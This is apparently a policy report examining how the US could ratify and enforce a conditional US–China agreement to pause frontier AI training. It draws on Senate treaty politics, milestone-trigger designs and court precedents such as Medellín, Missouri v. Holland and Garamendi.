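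Senator Jim Banks does not reject all cooperation with China. His office published a test he proposed for deciding what to discuss with Beijing, which is whether the United States would want a policy for its own security even if China cheated. A rule that developers report dangerous incidents to the US government could pass this test, and Banks asked officials what companies should have to report. Telling China about an American breakthrough would almost certainly fail it. The pause would too, unless senators came to believe that the AI was dangerous enough for the United States to stop by itself.

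Other Republicans are less hostile to talks but also want the United States to stay ahead. Steve Daines praised Trump and Xi for working together constructively but insisted that the United States continue to lead in AI, IANS reported. Tom Cotton co-sponsored a resolution with the Democrat Chris Coons on American "primacy" in AI and on keeping advanced chips from China, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). On AI, the two parties have so far agreed more readily on restricting China than on making promises to it.

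Some Republicans do support stricter domestic rules. Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But two weeks later, wider talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). If senators cannot find 60 votes for domestic rules, they are unlikely to find 67 for an agreement that also involves China.

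Trump could do more than anyone to change this. Many Republican senators follow him, and they might accept from him a deal that they would call surrender if it came from a Democrat. For now he is not offering one, and the Senate cannot consent to a treaty that the president has not sent it. About a week after the September summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026) and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

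Some of the best evidence of Republican interest comes from the House, which has no vote on treaties. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group of House members, published a letter from its co-chairs and AI working group asking Trump for stronger coordination with China on AI testing and incident reporting. One of the co-chairs, Brian Fitzpatrick, is a Republican. He could vote on the agreement if it went through both houses as a statute.

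### What voters want

Polls show broad support for caution about AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute that year, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion.

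Neither question was about a treaty with China. Most people in the Gallup survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so the same voters could support safety rules and oppose the treaty in the worked example. It would be more useful to tell respondents the treaty's terms, including Chinese inspectors in American data centres, and then ask them whether senators should approve it.

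### The argument over two-thirds

The two-thirds rule partly reflects a dispute from the 1780s. John Jay, who handled foreign affairs before the Constitution, was willing to give up American navigation of the Mississippi for a time in return for a trade treaty with Spain. Northern states stood to gain from the trade, but southern states needed the river. The rule made it harder for one part of the country to bargain away another's interests.

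Defenders of the two-thirds rule can make a similar argument about AI. A pause would fall heavily on a few companies and the places that depend on them, and a mistake could affect national security for decades. It seems reasonable to require support from both parties before accepting that risk.

The two-thirds rule may also help the president abroad. *The President and International Commitments* (Martin 2005) argues that presidents choose the treaty form partly to signal that they are serious, because it takes more effort. A vote of 67 senators would give China evidence of US commitment that Trump's signature could not. If the Democrats still held 56 seats, at least eleven of the 67 would have to be Republicans, so the next president would inherit an agreement that both parties had supported.

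The objection to the two-thirds rule is that a small minority can block what most people want. The seventeen least populous states have less than a tenth of the country's people but 34 senators, enough to block a treaty. Those states include both Vermont and Wyoming, so they are unlikely to vote together. But the rule often does defeat a majority. The Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany and created the League of Nations, failed in March 1920 even though the Senate voted 49–35 for it. In 1945 the House voted 288–88 for a constitutional amendment that would have let simple majorities of both houses approve treaties. The Senate, which would have lost its special role in approving them, did not take it up.

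The five votes in the table give the objection only limited support. Only one of those treaties, the disability convention, won a majority but fell short of two-thirds, and the test ban would have failed even if a simple majority had been enough. The two-thirds rule probably stops more treaties before a vote, when leaders drop a treaty that has 55 or 60 supporters. Those cases are hard to count because nobody knows how senators would have voted.

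In the worked example, the main benefit of the two-thirds rule is political credibility, which would be valuable because the pause might not begin until several years after the signing. But the pause needs a statute either way. With 56 Democrats, supporters would need four Republicans to end debate on that statute and eleven to consent to the treaty. If they had only four, they could approve the agreement in the statute itself. If they insisted on a treaty, they would have to persuade seven more while AI developers kept working towards the milestone.

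## Drafting obligations that take effect at an AI milestone

Senators could approve an AI agreement years before any AI passes the milestone at which its obligations are meant to start. If the obligations need another vote after the milestone, senators will have approved little more than the subject of a future negotiation. If the obligations start automatically, someone has to decide whether the milestone has been passed, and that decision can halt a large part of an industry or let it carry on.

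Drafters have five main designs to choose from:

- duties that lie dormant in a ratified agreement;
- a framework agreement with later protocols;
- decisions by a body of the parties;
- later executive agreements made under a treaty; and
- a US statute that takes effect when the president finds that the event has occurred.

All five depend on a definition of the milestone that officials can apply.

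### Defining the milestone

The worked example refers only to "an agreed milestone in automating AI research". Negotiators would have to define that milestone in measurable terms, most obviously the compute used in training or the results of a test.

Compute is easier to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate models trained with compute above a set threshold, ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Developers have already trained models above all of these thresholds, so a duty tied to any of them would apply immediately. A higher threshold would soon be outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a training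 run could achieve what once took 27 times as much compute.

A test of what the AI can do is closer to the danger, but testing is still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues point out that changing the wording of a prompt can significantly alter a result, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think its tests can certify a system as safe. They also discuss researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability probably lacks it, but a model that passes may still be unable to do the real task. He recommends tests demanding enough that a pass would persuade policymakers to act. For the worked example, that might mean giving the AI a real research project and comparing its work with that of the developer's own staff.

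A developer could avoid the milestone by not running the test, or a government could sit on the result. The agreement therefore needs a rule for missing results. This invented clause supplies one:

> (1) Each Party shall require its developers to run the test in Annex A on any AI trained with more than 10^26 operations before using that AI in their own research. (2) An AI passes the milestone when it reaches the score stated in Annex A. (3) If a Party gives credible evidence that a developer has not run the test, the AI counts as having passed the milestone unless the other Party supplies a test result within 14 days.

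The third paragraph puts the burden of proof on the government that has access to the developer. The researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil favour a similar principle for AI regulation generally, in which developers would have to show that a system is safe. The risk is that China could use weak evidence to demand to examine American models, and the two sides would argue at length over what counts as "credible".

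### Dormant duties in a ratified agreement

In the most direct design, the United States and China ratify the whole agreement now and it enters into force, but the three duties apply only once an AI passes the milestone.

The United States has already accepted treaty duties that apply only after a specified event. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 requires each ally to help another that comes under armed attack, and the allies first invoked it in September 2001, 52 years later. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a member to admit inspectors to a suspected site if another member requests a "challenge inspection", though no member has ever requested one.

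The treaty's text determines who decides whether the trigger has been met. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, each ally judges for itself what action is necessary. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the suspected government cannot block it alone.

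For AI, negotiators could let each government certify its own developers' progress, which senators would probably prefer and China would distrust. They could instead require a joint finding that the milestone has been reached, but then either government could keep the obligations from taking effect. Self-certification with a deadline and a rule for what happens if results are missing seems the best compromise, because a government that wanted to delay would at least have to give a false answer.

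**The president could still refuse.** If he denied in bad faith that an American AI had passed, the United States would break the agreement, but China could do little except complain or stop complying itself. Congress can also give him grounds in domestic law to refuse. The 1998 statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny an inspection that he thinks may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception.

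If Congress had already passed the implementing legislation, the duties could begin within days of the milestone without further action by Congress. Without that legislation, officials could notify China but could not order the pause. The safest course is for the president to ratify only after the legislation has passed.

The main drawback is that negotiators have to write the inspection rules and the compute limit before they know what AI will look like at the milestone. If they guess badly, the obligations will take effect as planned but won't suit the AI they apply to.

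### A framework agreement with later protocols

With a framework agreement, the parties don't have to guess in advance what precise duties they will need. They first accept general aims and set up meetings, and later negotiate the duties in separate agreements called protocols. The UN climate convention of 1992 works this way.

According to Scholefield and colleagues, the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas argue for this approach because a framework can be specific where governments already agree and the science is clear, and leave the rest for later. Because a framework could easily become too vague, Villalobos and Maas recommend listing the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each one.

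Adding obligations by protocol is difficult in the United States because each protocol normally needs fresh Senate consent. When the Senate considered the climate convention, the Foreign Relations Committee wrote in its report that any later agreement on binding targets and timetables would have to come back to the Senate. The Senate consented to the convention four months after it was signed, but the Kyoto Protocol, which contained the targets, was never submitted to the Senate.

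Under a framework, reaching the milestone imposes no pause, so nobody needs to certify it in a legal sense. At most, reaching it could oblige the governments to begin talks. The president could join the talks and refuse to sign the resulting protocol, or sign it and never send it to the Senate. To ratify it, he would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and then both houses would have to pass the implementing statute.

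The time between agreement on a treaty and the Senate's consent can vary widely, as two ozone agreements show. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was a protocol to a 1985 framework convention. The United States signed the protocol in September 1987, and the Senate consented six months later. The Senate consented to the protocol's Kigali Amendment nearly six years after governments adopted it. Neither figure includes the negotiations.

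Six months would be fast for the Senate, but if automated research speeds up AI as much as Scher and colleagues expect, a protocol approved that quickly might still take effect after the event it was meant to control. A framework is more useful for matters that can wait, such as how inspectors should handle trade secrets.

### Decisions by a body of the parties

The governments could also create a joint body and let it set the details when they are needed. It might choose which data centres to inspect or lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. The United States would consent once to the body's powers rather than to each decision.

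The Montreal Protocol gives its parties powers of this kind. They can "adjust" the timetable for phasing out a chemical, and the adjustment binds every party without a new ratification. They can also make "decisions" about matters the text leaves open. A dispute over the pesticide methyl bromide tested the legal effect of those decisions in American courts.

In 1997 the parties adjusted the protocol so that developed countries would stop producing methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" they approved. The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 metric tons. In March 2004 the parties allowed it 8,942 tons for 2005, of which 7,659 could be new production. They also decided that governments should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then allowed the full 7,659 tons of new production without subtracting the stockpile, which may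 have been as large as the whole exemption.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for ignoring the parties' decisions and lost. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Randolph (2006) held for the federal appeals court in Washington that the decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. If they were law, he reasoned, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or let that body amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. He read the statute to avoid that constitutional question.

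In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Edwards agreed that the group should lose but called the holding "precise and limited". The Supreme Court had not decided whether American courts can enforce such decisions. Commentary at the time, including Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), questioned whether the decisions were only political commitments. Such decisions can matter between governments even if American courts will not apply them.

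The ruling means that a US–China body should not be the source of any order to an American AI company. If Congress required developers to obey "whatever compute limit the joint body sets", a developer would argue that Congress had given Beijing half of a legislative power, and might well win. Congress could instead let the body propose a limit and let the secretary of commerce adopt it under criteria in the statute, so that the order would come from the US government.

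Another solution is to reverse the default, as the Montreal Protocol does for methyl bromide. The agreement and the statute would prohibit training runs above the limit after the milestone, "except to the extent that the joint review permits them". The prohibition would come from text that Congress had approved, and the review body could only relax it. If the two governments deadlocked, the pause would continue. Members of Congress would see that as a danger too, so they would probably insist on a time limit.

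In this design, an international body certifies that the AI milestone has been reached. The president can block certification if it requires the American representative's agreement, but if the body can act by majority, the United States may be outvoted. A body with only two members avoids this problem, but it cannot act when they disagree. A 1944 treaty between the United States and Mexico offers a partial remedy. Under it, many decisions of their joint boundary and water commission count as approved unless one government objects within 30 days.

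Congress would not need to vote at the milestone if it had already given an agency the power to act. But agencies can be slow. The ozone parties deadlocked over the exemptions in November 2003 and took four more months to agree. The EPA then took another nine months to publish its final rule, in December 2004. Congress could shorten the domestic stage by letting the secretary issue an emergency order before taking public comments.

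Congress has also taken back some of this flexibility. Although it had accepted adjustments to the Montreal Protocol as part of US law, it told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide no faster than the timetable in effect on 21 October 1998. It might similarly freeze an AI compute limit if it thought the body was going too far.

### Later executive agreements made under a treaty

The Senate could consent to a treaty that authorizes the president to settle later details by executive agreement. The president could then bind the country to those details at the milestone without going back to the Senate.

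The leading case, *Wilson v. Girard* (1957), involved a conditional obligation. In a 1951 security treaty, Japan and the United States agreed to set the conditions for American forces in Japan through "administrative agreements". In the first of these, signed in February 1952, the United States promised that once a NATO agreement on the legal status of troops took effect, it would make a similar agreement with Japan about criminal trials. The NATO agreement took effect on 23 August 1953. The United States and Japan signed the promised protocol 37 days later, and it took effect 30 days after that.

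In January 1957, William Girard, an American soldier guarding a machine gun on a Japanese firing range, fired an empty cartridge case from a grenade launcher and killed a woman named Naka Sakai. The protocol gave the United States the first right to try soldiers for acts done on official duty, but allowed it to waive that right. The president approved handing Girard to Japan, and Girard sued to stop the transfer.

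The U.S. Supreme Court allowed it, holding that the Senate had authorized both the 1952 agreement and the protocol by consenting to the security treaty. The justices relied heavily on the fact that the Senate had considered the 1952 agreement before it approved the treaty, and knew of the promise to Japan when it later approved the NATO agreement.

That reliance limits the case as a precedent. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether the Court would have ruled the same way if the Senate had not known of the planned agreement. Mulligan notes that senators have sometimes disputed whether a treaty authorized what a president did under it. A clause allowing "further agreements on AI safety" would therefore be a poor basis for a pause. The president should send the Senate the draft executive agreement with the treaty, so that only the date and a few numbers remain open.

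Senators could also put the permission in their own resolution. The Congressional Research Service reports at least two recent cases in which the State Department cited a condition in a Senate resolution as authority for an executive agreement. The department has otherwise relied on treaties for such authority less often than on statutes or the president's constitutional powers.

*Wilson v. Girard* is even less useful for domestic enforcement. In that case, the government gave up its right to try one of its own soldiers in a foreign country. The Court did not consider whether an executive agreement under a treaty could force a private company in the United States to shut down its computers, and the government would still need a statute to do that.

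The dispute also shows how hard it can be to certify even an ordinary fact. The commanding officer certified that Girard had fired the shot on official duty. Two days later, Japanese officials gave notice that they had evidence to the contrary. A joint committee deliberated at length without agreeing, then referred the question to the two governments, which settled it politically. Whether an AI milestone had been reached would be a much more technical question, and more would depend on the answer.

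Under this design the president effectively certifies the trigger by signing the later agreement, and he can refuse to sign. The treaty could oblige him to sign, as the promise to Japan did, but an American court would be very unlikely to order a president to sign an international agreement. Congress would receive the text under the Case Act but would not have to vote. If the AI agreement took as long as the one with Japan, it would take effect 67 days after the milestone.

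### A statute that waits for a finding

Congress can write the duties into a statute now and make them apply when the president or another official finds that an AI has passed the milestone. Courts have accepted this technique for more than two centuries.

In 1810 Congress passed a law providing that if either Britain or France stopped interfering with American shipping and the other did not, a ban on trade would return against the one that refused. That November, President James Madison relied on a French letter to proclaim that France had complied, and the ban on British goods returned. France kept seizing American ships, but in 1813 the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a British cargo in a case about the brig *Aurora*, because Congress could make a law depend on the president's proclamation.

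In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a conditional tariff. The act let sugar, coffee and some other goods into the country free of duty. If the president was satisfied that a country exporting them charged "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable" duties on American products, he had to suspend the exemption for that country, and rates listed in the act would apply. The importer Marshall Field & Co. argued that this gave him legislative power. The Court disagreed because Congress had decided what would happen and the president only had to determine whether the condition had been met. Two justices thought that deciding what was "unreasonable" involved more than finding a fact.

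In *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court let the president choose the tariff rate as well. Congress had told him to adjust tariffs, within limits, to equalize the costs of production at home and abroad. Calvin Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four to six cents a pound, and an importer sued. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test courts still use.

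A pause tied to an AI milestone should pass the nondelegation test if Congress defines the milestone and specifies the response. An instruction to act when AI became "too dangerous" would be more open to challenge. It would also invite judges to ask whether Congress had really authorized such an important step, as several justices did in the tariff case.

Getting the president to make the finding is harder. In the 1980s, a law cut a country's fishing rights in American waters if the secretary of commerce certified that its people were undermining the international whaling convention. Japanese whalers exceeded their quota, but the secretary agreed not to certify Japan if it stopped commercial whaling by 1988. Conservation groups sued, and lower courts ordered him to certify. In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), the Supreme Court reversed those orders 5–4, holding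 that the law did not clearly require certification every time a country exceeded its quota.

The statute proposed earlier for the worked example has the same weakness, because the pause begins only when "the president finds" that an AI has passed. Congress should assign the finding to the secretary of commerce. The general law on suing federal agencies covers department heads but, as the Supreme Court held in 1992, does not cover the president. Congress should also decide what happens if the secretary does nothing:

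> Within two days of a developer's report, the secretary of commerce shall decide whether the AI has passed the milestone. If the secretary has not decided by then, the AI counts as having passed, and the secretary shall order the pause.

A president who opposed the pause could still tell the secretary to find that the AI had failed the test. Outsiders would have trouble challenging that finding in court, since they would first have to show that it harmed them. In the methyl bromide case, the environmental group could sue because the risk estimates implied that two to four of its nearly half a million members would develop cancer, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for a training run.

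Once the statute is in force, Congress does not need to vote at the milestone, and the pause can begin in two days. But a statute alone creates no obligation to China, so Congress could repeal it the following week without breaking international law. Congress could make the American pause conditional on a Chinese one, much as the 1890 tariff depended on what other countries charged, but China would still be relying on American domestic politics to keep the statute in force.

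### The worked example under each design

The table gives rough times, counted from the day an AI passes the milestone. Unless noted otherwise, they apply if Congress has already passed a statute letting officials order inspections and the pause, and if the president cooperates.

| Design | Notify China | Admit inspectors | Pause training runs | Vote needed after the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
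| Dormant duties | 3 days | 30 days | 2 days | None |
| Dormant duties, no statute | 3 days | 30 days at government sites or with the owner's consent; otherwise months or years | Months or years | Both houses |
| Framework and protocol | 6 months to 6 years after signing, or never | The same | The same | Two-thirds of the Senate |
| Body of the parties | Days to 4 months | 1 to 13 months | Days to 13 months | None |
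| Executive agreement under a treaty | About 2 months | About 3 months | About 2 months | None |
| Statute with no agreement | 3 days | 30 days | 2 days | None, but China has no legal right to any of it |

The longer times for the body of the parties come from the methyl bromide exemptions, and the longer times for the executive agreement come from the protocol with Japan. The president could tell China sooner as a courtesy.

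Every route to a quick pause requires Congress to pass the statute beforehand. The best arrangement is probably a mixture in which the agreement contains the three dormant duties, the statute gives officials the power to carry them out, and a joint body in which the United States has a veto proposes changes to the numbers. Supporters would have to do nearly all the political work before anyone reached the milestone, at a time when many members of Congress would see no hurry.

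### What AI proposals say about triggers

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty", which would create something close to a dormant duty. From the start, developers of models above a compute threshold would have to accept audits by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Member countries would have to ensure that a model's development paused, but only if an institute determined that the model posed an unacceptable risk.

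The proposal specifies who decides whether a pause is required, but not what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. It calls for the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet it requires a pause only if they determine that it does. Because the tests are immature, an institute might often be unable to reach either conclusion, and a drafter would have to decide whether training continues in the meantime.

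It is also unclear which country's institute would decide whether the milestone has been reached. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to examine the most sensitive details only of models developed in its own country, and that other institutes would have to recognize its results. China would then depend on an American agency's finding about an American company. When the review appeared, China had no single official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organizations that together did similar work.

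Scholefield and colleagues compare treaties with framework conventions and non-binding alternatives, and report other researchers' doubts that governments could ratify a treaty soon, but they do not discuss how the United States would join. They leave enforcement to each country without asking what would let an American official stop a training run. They also want the institutes to revise the compute threshold. If a foreign institute's revision were meant to bind American developers directly, it would raise the problem from the methyl bromide case.

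In notes to its 2025 draft treaty, MIRI rejected waiting and advised against smaller steps that would only preserve the option of a later shutdown, because it considered the situation already out of hand. Scher and colleagues give a technical reason not to wait. Once an AI that can automate research exists, limits on training are not enough, because the AI could keep finding better algorithms while it runs. Governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive inspections.

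That is a serious criticism of the worked example, because its pause covers training runs above a compute limit. A developer could obey it and still keep thousands of copies of the AI working on research. Negotiators could add a duty to stop using the AI for research, but inspectors would find that much harder to check. Negotiators could also set the milestone lower, at an AI that does a substantial part of the research but still needs people for the rest.

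In MIRI's revised draft, the main limits apply as soon as the agreement is in force, but the draft also contains several conditional powers. A technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. Its director could change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection.

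The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and act only by consensus. Each could therefore veto inspections on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out the voting rule that keeps a suspected government from vetoing an inspection of its own sites.

The American veto makes the draft easier to reconcile with US law. In the earlier version, a fifteen-member council could have kept an emergency threshold in place by majority vote, so the United States might have had to accept a stricter limit that it had voted against. The revised draft would require US agreement to keep such a limit in place. But the council could amend the main articles by consensus, and the amendments would take effect without ratification. A president could then change the country's treaty obligations through his representative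 on the council. In their articles on thresholds and amendments, Scher and colleagues do not discuss the Senate's role.

Elsewhere, they cite the US statutes that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol as precedents for restricting private companies. They also suggest that the government could use eminent domain, with compensation, to move AI chips into monitored sites. Congress would need to pass a law to implement the draft, as it did for those two treaties.

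### Is it easier to approve a duty that may never apply?

Supporters of a conditional agreement can argue that even senators who doubt the danger give up almost nothing by voting for it. No company has to stop anything when the Senate votes, and none ever will if AI never automates research. Neither government can be sure whose developer will pass the milestone first, so both have a reason to choose fair rules.

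Senators have often objected to conditional promises because they cannot know what they are agreeing to. The Covenant of the League of Nations, part of the Treaty of Versailles, obliged members to preserve one another's territory against outside aggression. Opponents led by Henry Cabot Lodge feared that this obligation would draw the United States into wars it had not chosen. Under Lodge's reservation, the United States would have had no such obligation unless Congress approved action in each particular case. Woodrow Wilson would not accept Lodge's reservations, and the treaty failed in the Senate.

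The Senate approved the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949 by 82 votes to 13, although the treaty contained a promise to help allies in a future war. The Soviet threat had changed many minds by then. The drafting also helped, because each ally promised only "such action as it deems necessary", and a separate article preserved each country's constitutional procedures.

Senators therefore accept duties that may never apply, particularly if the United States keeps control over how it responds when they take effect. Keeping that control would suit the notification duty but defeat the purpose of the pause, since China would get little from a promise that the United States would stop training only if it then thought this necessary.

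The claim that the duty may never apply is also weaker for AI than it was for an attack on Norway. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited experts whose median predictions for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. The sponsors of the superintelligence bill think today's models can already do some of it. American developers are ahead of their Chinese rivals, so a senator would have good reason to expect the first pause to fall on an American company. Senator Jim Banks already opposes giving up that lead at this milestone.

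Conditional drafting may still win some votes, especially from senators who doubt that the milestone is close. It would help more if the text answered the usual objections to open-ended promises. The agreement could name the test for the milestone, limit the pause to 90 days and require both governments to approve any extension. China and the Senate would then know exactly what they were getting. Supporters of a longer halt would think 90 days far too short, but they could use that time to ask for a longer pause with the evidence available.

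## Enforcing an international AI obligation against US developers

The agreement with China, however precise, binds only the two governments. The private companies that would have to stop training or admit inspectors need to obey it only if it has become US law. The courts have explained when that happens, most clearly in Medellín v. Texas (2008), a death penalty case.

### Medellín and the president's memorandum

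In 1993, police in Houston arrested José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, for murdering two teenage girls. A Texas court sentenced him to death. The police had never told him that a treaty entitled him to have the Mexican consulate informed of his arrest.

Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court, which ruled in 2004 that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín. It had to review their convictions even if they had complained too late under state rules. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the ruling. The Texas courts refused, and Medellín appealed.

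Medellín lost by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). Everyone agreed that the United States owed Mexico the review under international law. But Chief Justice John Roberts held that the treaties behind the International Court of Justice's ruling were not self-executing, so Texas judges could not apply them without a statute. He relied mainly on the text. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions, which Roberts read as a promise of later action by the president and Congress. The Charter's only remedy for a country that refuses is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

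Bush's memorandum did not make the ruling binding on state courts. The government argued that the treaties implicitly authorized him to carry it out. Roberts replied that the Senate had consented to treaties with no domestic force of their own, so they could hardly have authorized the president to supply that force alone. He placed the memorandum in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power, where the president acts against the will of Congress. Past presidents' settlements of foreign claims did not support the memorandum either, because no president had previously ordered state courts to reopen criminal cases. Congress could have passed a statute to enforce the ruling but did not do so before Texas executed Medellín that August.

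This precedent is a problem for a president who has a ratified AI treaty but no implementing legislation. If the treaty is not self-executing, a developer can argue that the Senate deliberately withheld the power the president is claiming. The president would then be in a worse legal position than if he had never mentioned the treaty. The U.S. Supreme Court left him free to comply by other lawful means, such as the older statutes on emergencies and defence production, but those statutes are poorly suited to imposing a pause.

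### Could the pause be self-executing?

Negotiators could try to avoid the need for a statute through their choice of words. "Each Party undertakes to secure a pause" would almost certainly need one, but "No developer shall conduct a training run above the limit" is addressed to the company and reads much more like a law. In 2021 a federal appeals court found a treaty provision self-executing because the provision said that courts "shall" enforce arbitration agreements.

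The Chinese text could matter as much as the English one. Mulligan describes an 1819 treaty with Spain whose English text said that certain land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". In 1829 the Supreme Court held that this wording required further legislation. Four years later it considered the Spanish text, translated it as "shall remain ratified and confirmed", and held that no further legislation was needed.

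Lower courts have said that even a self-executing treaty cannot spend public money or create crimes by itself, because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress. A self-executing pause would therefore have no criminal penalties or budget for inspectors unless Congress passed legislation to provide them. Courts also presume that a self-executing agreement gives private parties no right to sue, so a developer that obeyed the pause probably could not sue under the treaty to stop a rival that ignored it.

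The Senate would probably declare an AI treaty not self-executing, as it often does, so courts could not enforce it directly against developers. Lower courts have applied the same test for self-execution to executive agreements, so using one instead of a treaty would not avoid it. The realistic course is for Congress to pass a statute.

### Congress's power to pass the statute

Congress can legislate only under powers that the Constitution gives it. One is the power to carry out treaties, which the Supreme Court interpreted broadly in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Congress had passed a law to protect migratory birds, but two federal trial courts ruled that wildlife was a matter for the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to implement it. Missouri challenged the new law, but the Court held that if the treaty was valid,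 so was the law, even if Congress could not have passed it without the treaty.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) made that power less certain. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover, who got a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she asked the Supreme Court to overturn or limit *Holland*. The majority declined to reconsider *Holland* and instead read the statute narrowly, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant the statute to cover ordinary local crimes. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas would have abandoned Holmes's reasoning. Mulligan notes that some scholars think *Holland* does not apply to executive agreements.

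An AI statute would probably not need *Holland*, because Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that this power covered marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because such crops together could affect the national market. A frontier training run is an easier case, since the developer buys chips from abroad, uses a great deal of electricity and usually intends to sell the result across the country. Even a model kept for the company's own research would help it make products for sale.

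The drafters should cite both powers, so that the pause survives if a court finds a defect in the agreement. In light of *Bond*, they should also state plainly whom the law covers. A high compute limit would help by making it clear that the law does not target a student with a laptop.

### When an agreement overrides state law

States also regulate AI. For example, California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Such rules would mostly be compatible with the US–China example, because a developer can publish a safety plan while pausing training. Conflict is more likely over secrecy, since a state might require a company to publish test results that the two governments had agreed to keep confidential.

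The closest precedent is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). In 1999 California ordered insurers doing business there to disclose every policy they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The order was meant to help Holocaust survivors and their families collect on unpaid policies. The Clinton administration preferred a voluntary approach. In July 2000 it signed an agreement with Germany on a compensation fund of 10 billion Deutschmarks, and promised only to use its "best efforts" to get states to respect the arrangement.

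Although the agreement did not mention overriding state law, the Supreme Court struck down California's disclosure law by five votes to four because it clearly conflicted with the president's foreign policy. The majority added that California's interest in these old European insurance policies was weak, so any doubt about the conflict would have to be resolved in the national government's favour.

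A president could cite *Garamendi* to challenge a state law that required developers to publish what the agreement kept secret. But the case involved wartime claims, a narrow area in which presidents have long made agreements alone. A state that regulates AI to protect its own residents also has a stronger interest than California had in insurance policies sold in prewar Europe. The president's argument would be even weaker if it rested on a political commitment.

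The better solution is to write the conflict rule into the federal statute and have it override only state rules that obstruct notification, inspections or the pause. A broader clause would turn the vote on the agreement into a vote on whether states may regulate AI at all, a question that has already divided Congress.

### How US law handles foreign inspectors

The 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*) requires officials to ask a plant's owner for consent before international inspectors enter. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". What happens after a refusal depends on the type of inspection.

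For a routine inspection, officials ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime. They must show, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection, that the inspectorate chose it by the proper method and that the visit will stay within annual limits. If they do, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. For a challenge inspection, they need the criminal warrant that the Senate insisted on in 1997. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorized inspection breaks the law.

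Inspectors may look at anything on the premises that is relevant to compliance, including records. But unless the convention requires it, they may not look at financial, pricing, personnel or research data.

Trade secrets get unusually strong protection. Confidential business information is exempt from public release, though the government can share it with the inspectorate and other member countries as the convention provides. Under the U.S. Code, an official who wilfully leaks it can get up to five years in prison, and the same rules cover the international inspectors. If an inspector takes or reveals a company's secrets without authorization, the company can sue the US government for compensation. Once the company presents enough initial evidence, the government has to disprove the claim.

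The act also requires the president to impose sanctions for at least five years on foreign governments that encourage leaks, though he can waive them for national security. The sanctions include a ban on landings by airlines the country owns. If Congress copied this for AI and one Chinese inspector took secrets home on Beijing's orders, the United States could bar China's state-owned airlines from landing, and the agreement would probably collapse.

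The president can refuse inspections of private as well as government plants on national security grounds, and he does not have to convince a judge.

The US nuclear inspection protocol instead excludes sensitive places from the start. The United States signed it in 1998 with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, the United States accepted inspections voluntarily, mainly to encourage others to do the same. The act implementing the protocol dates from 2006. Under the U.S. Code, the government may not declare or open to inspectors any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. US officials must accompany inspectors at all times, and the president must have counterintelligence risks at the open sites reviewed at least every five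 years.

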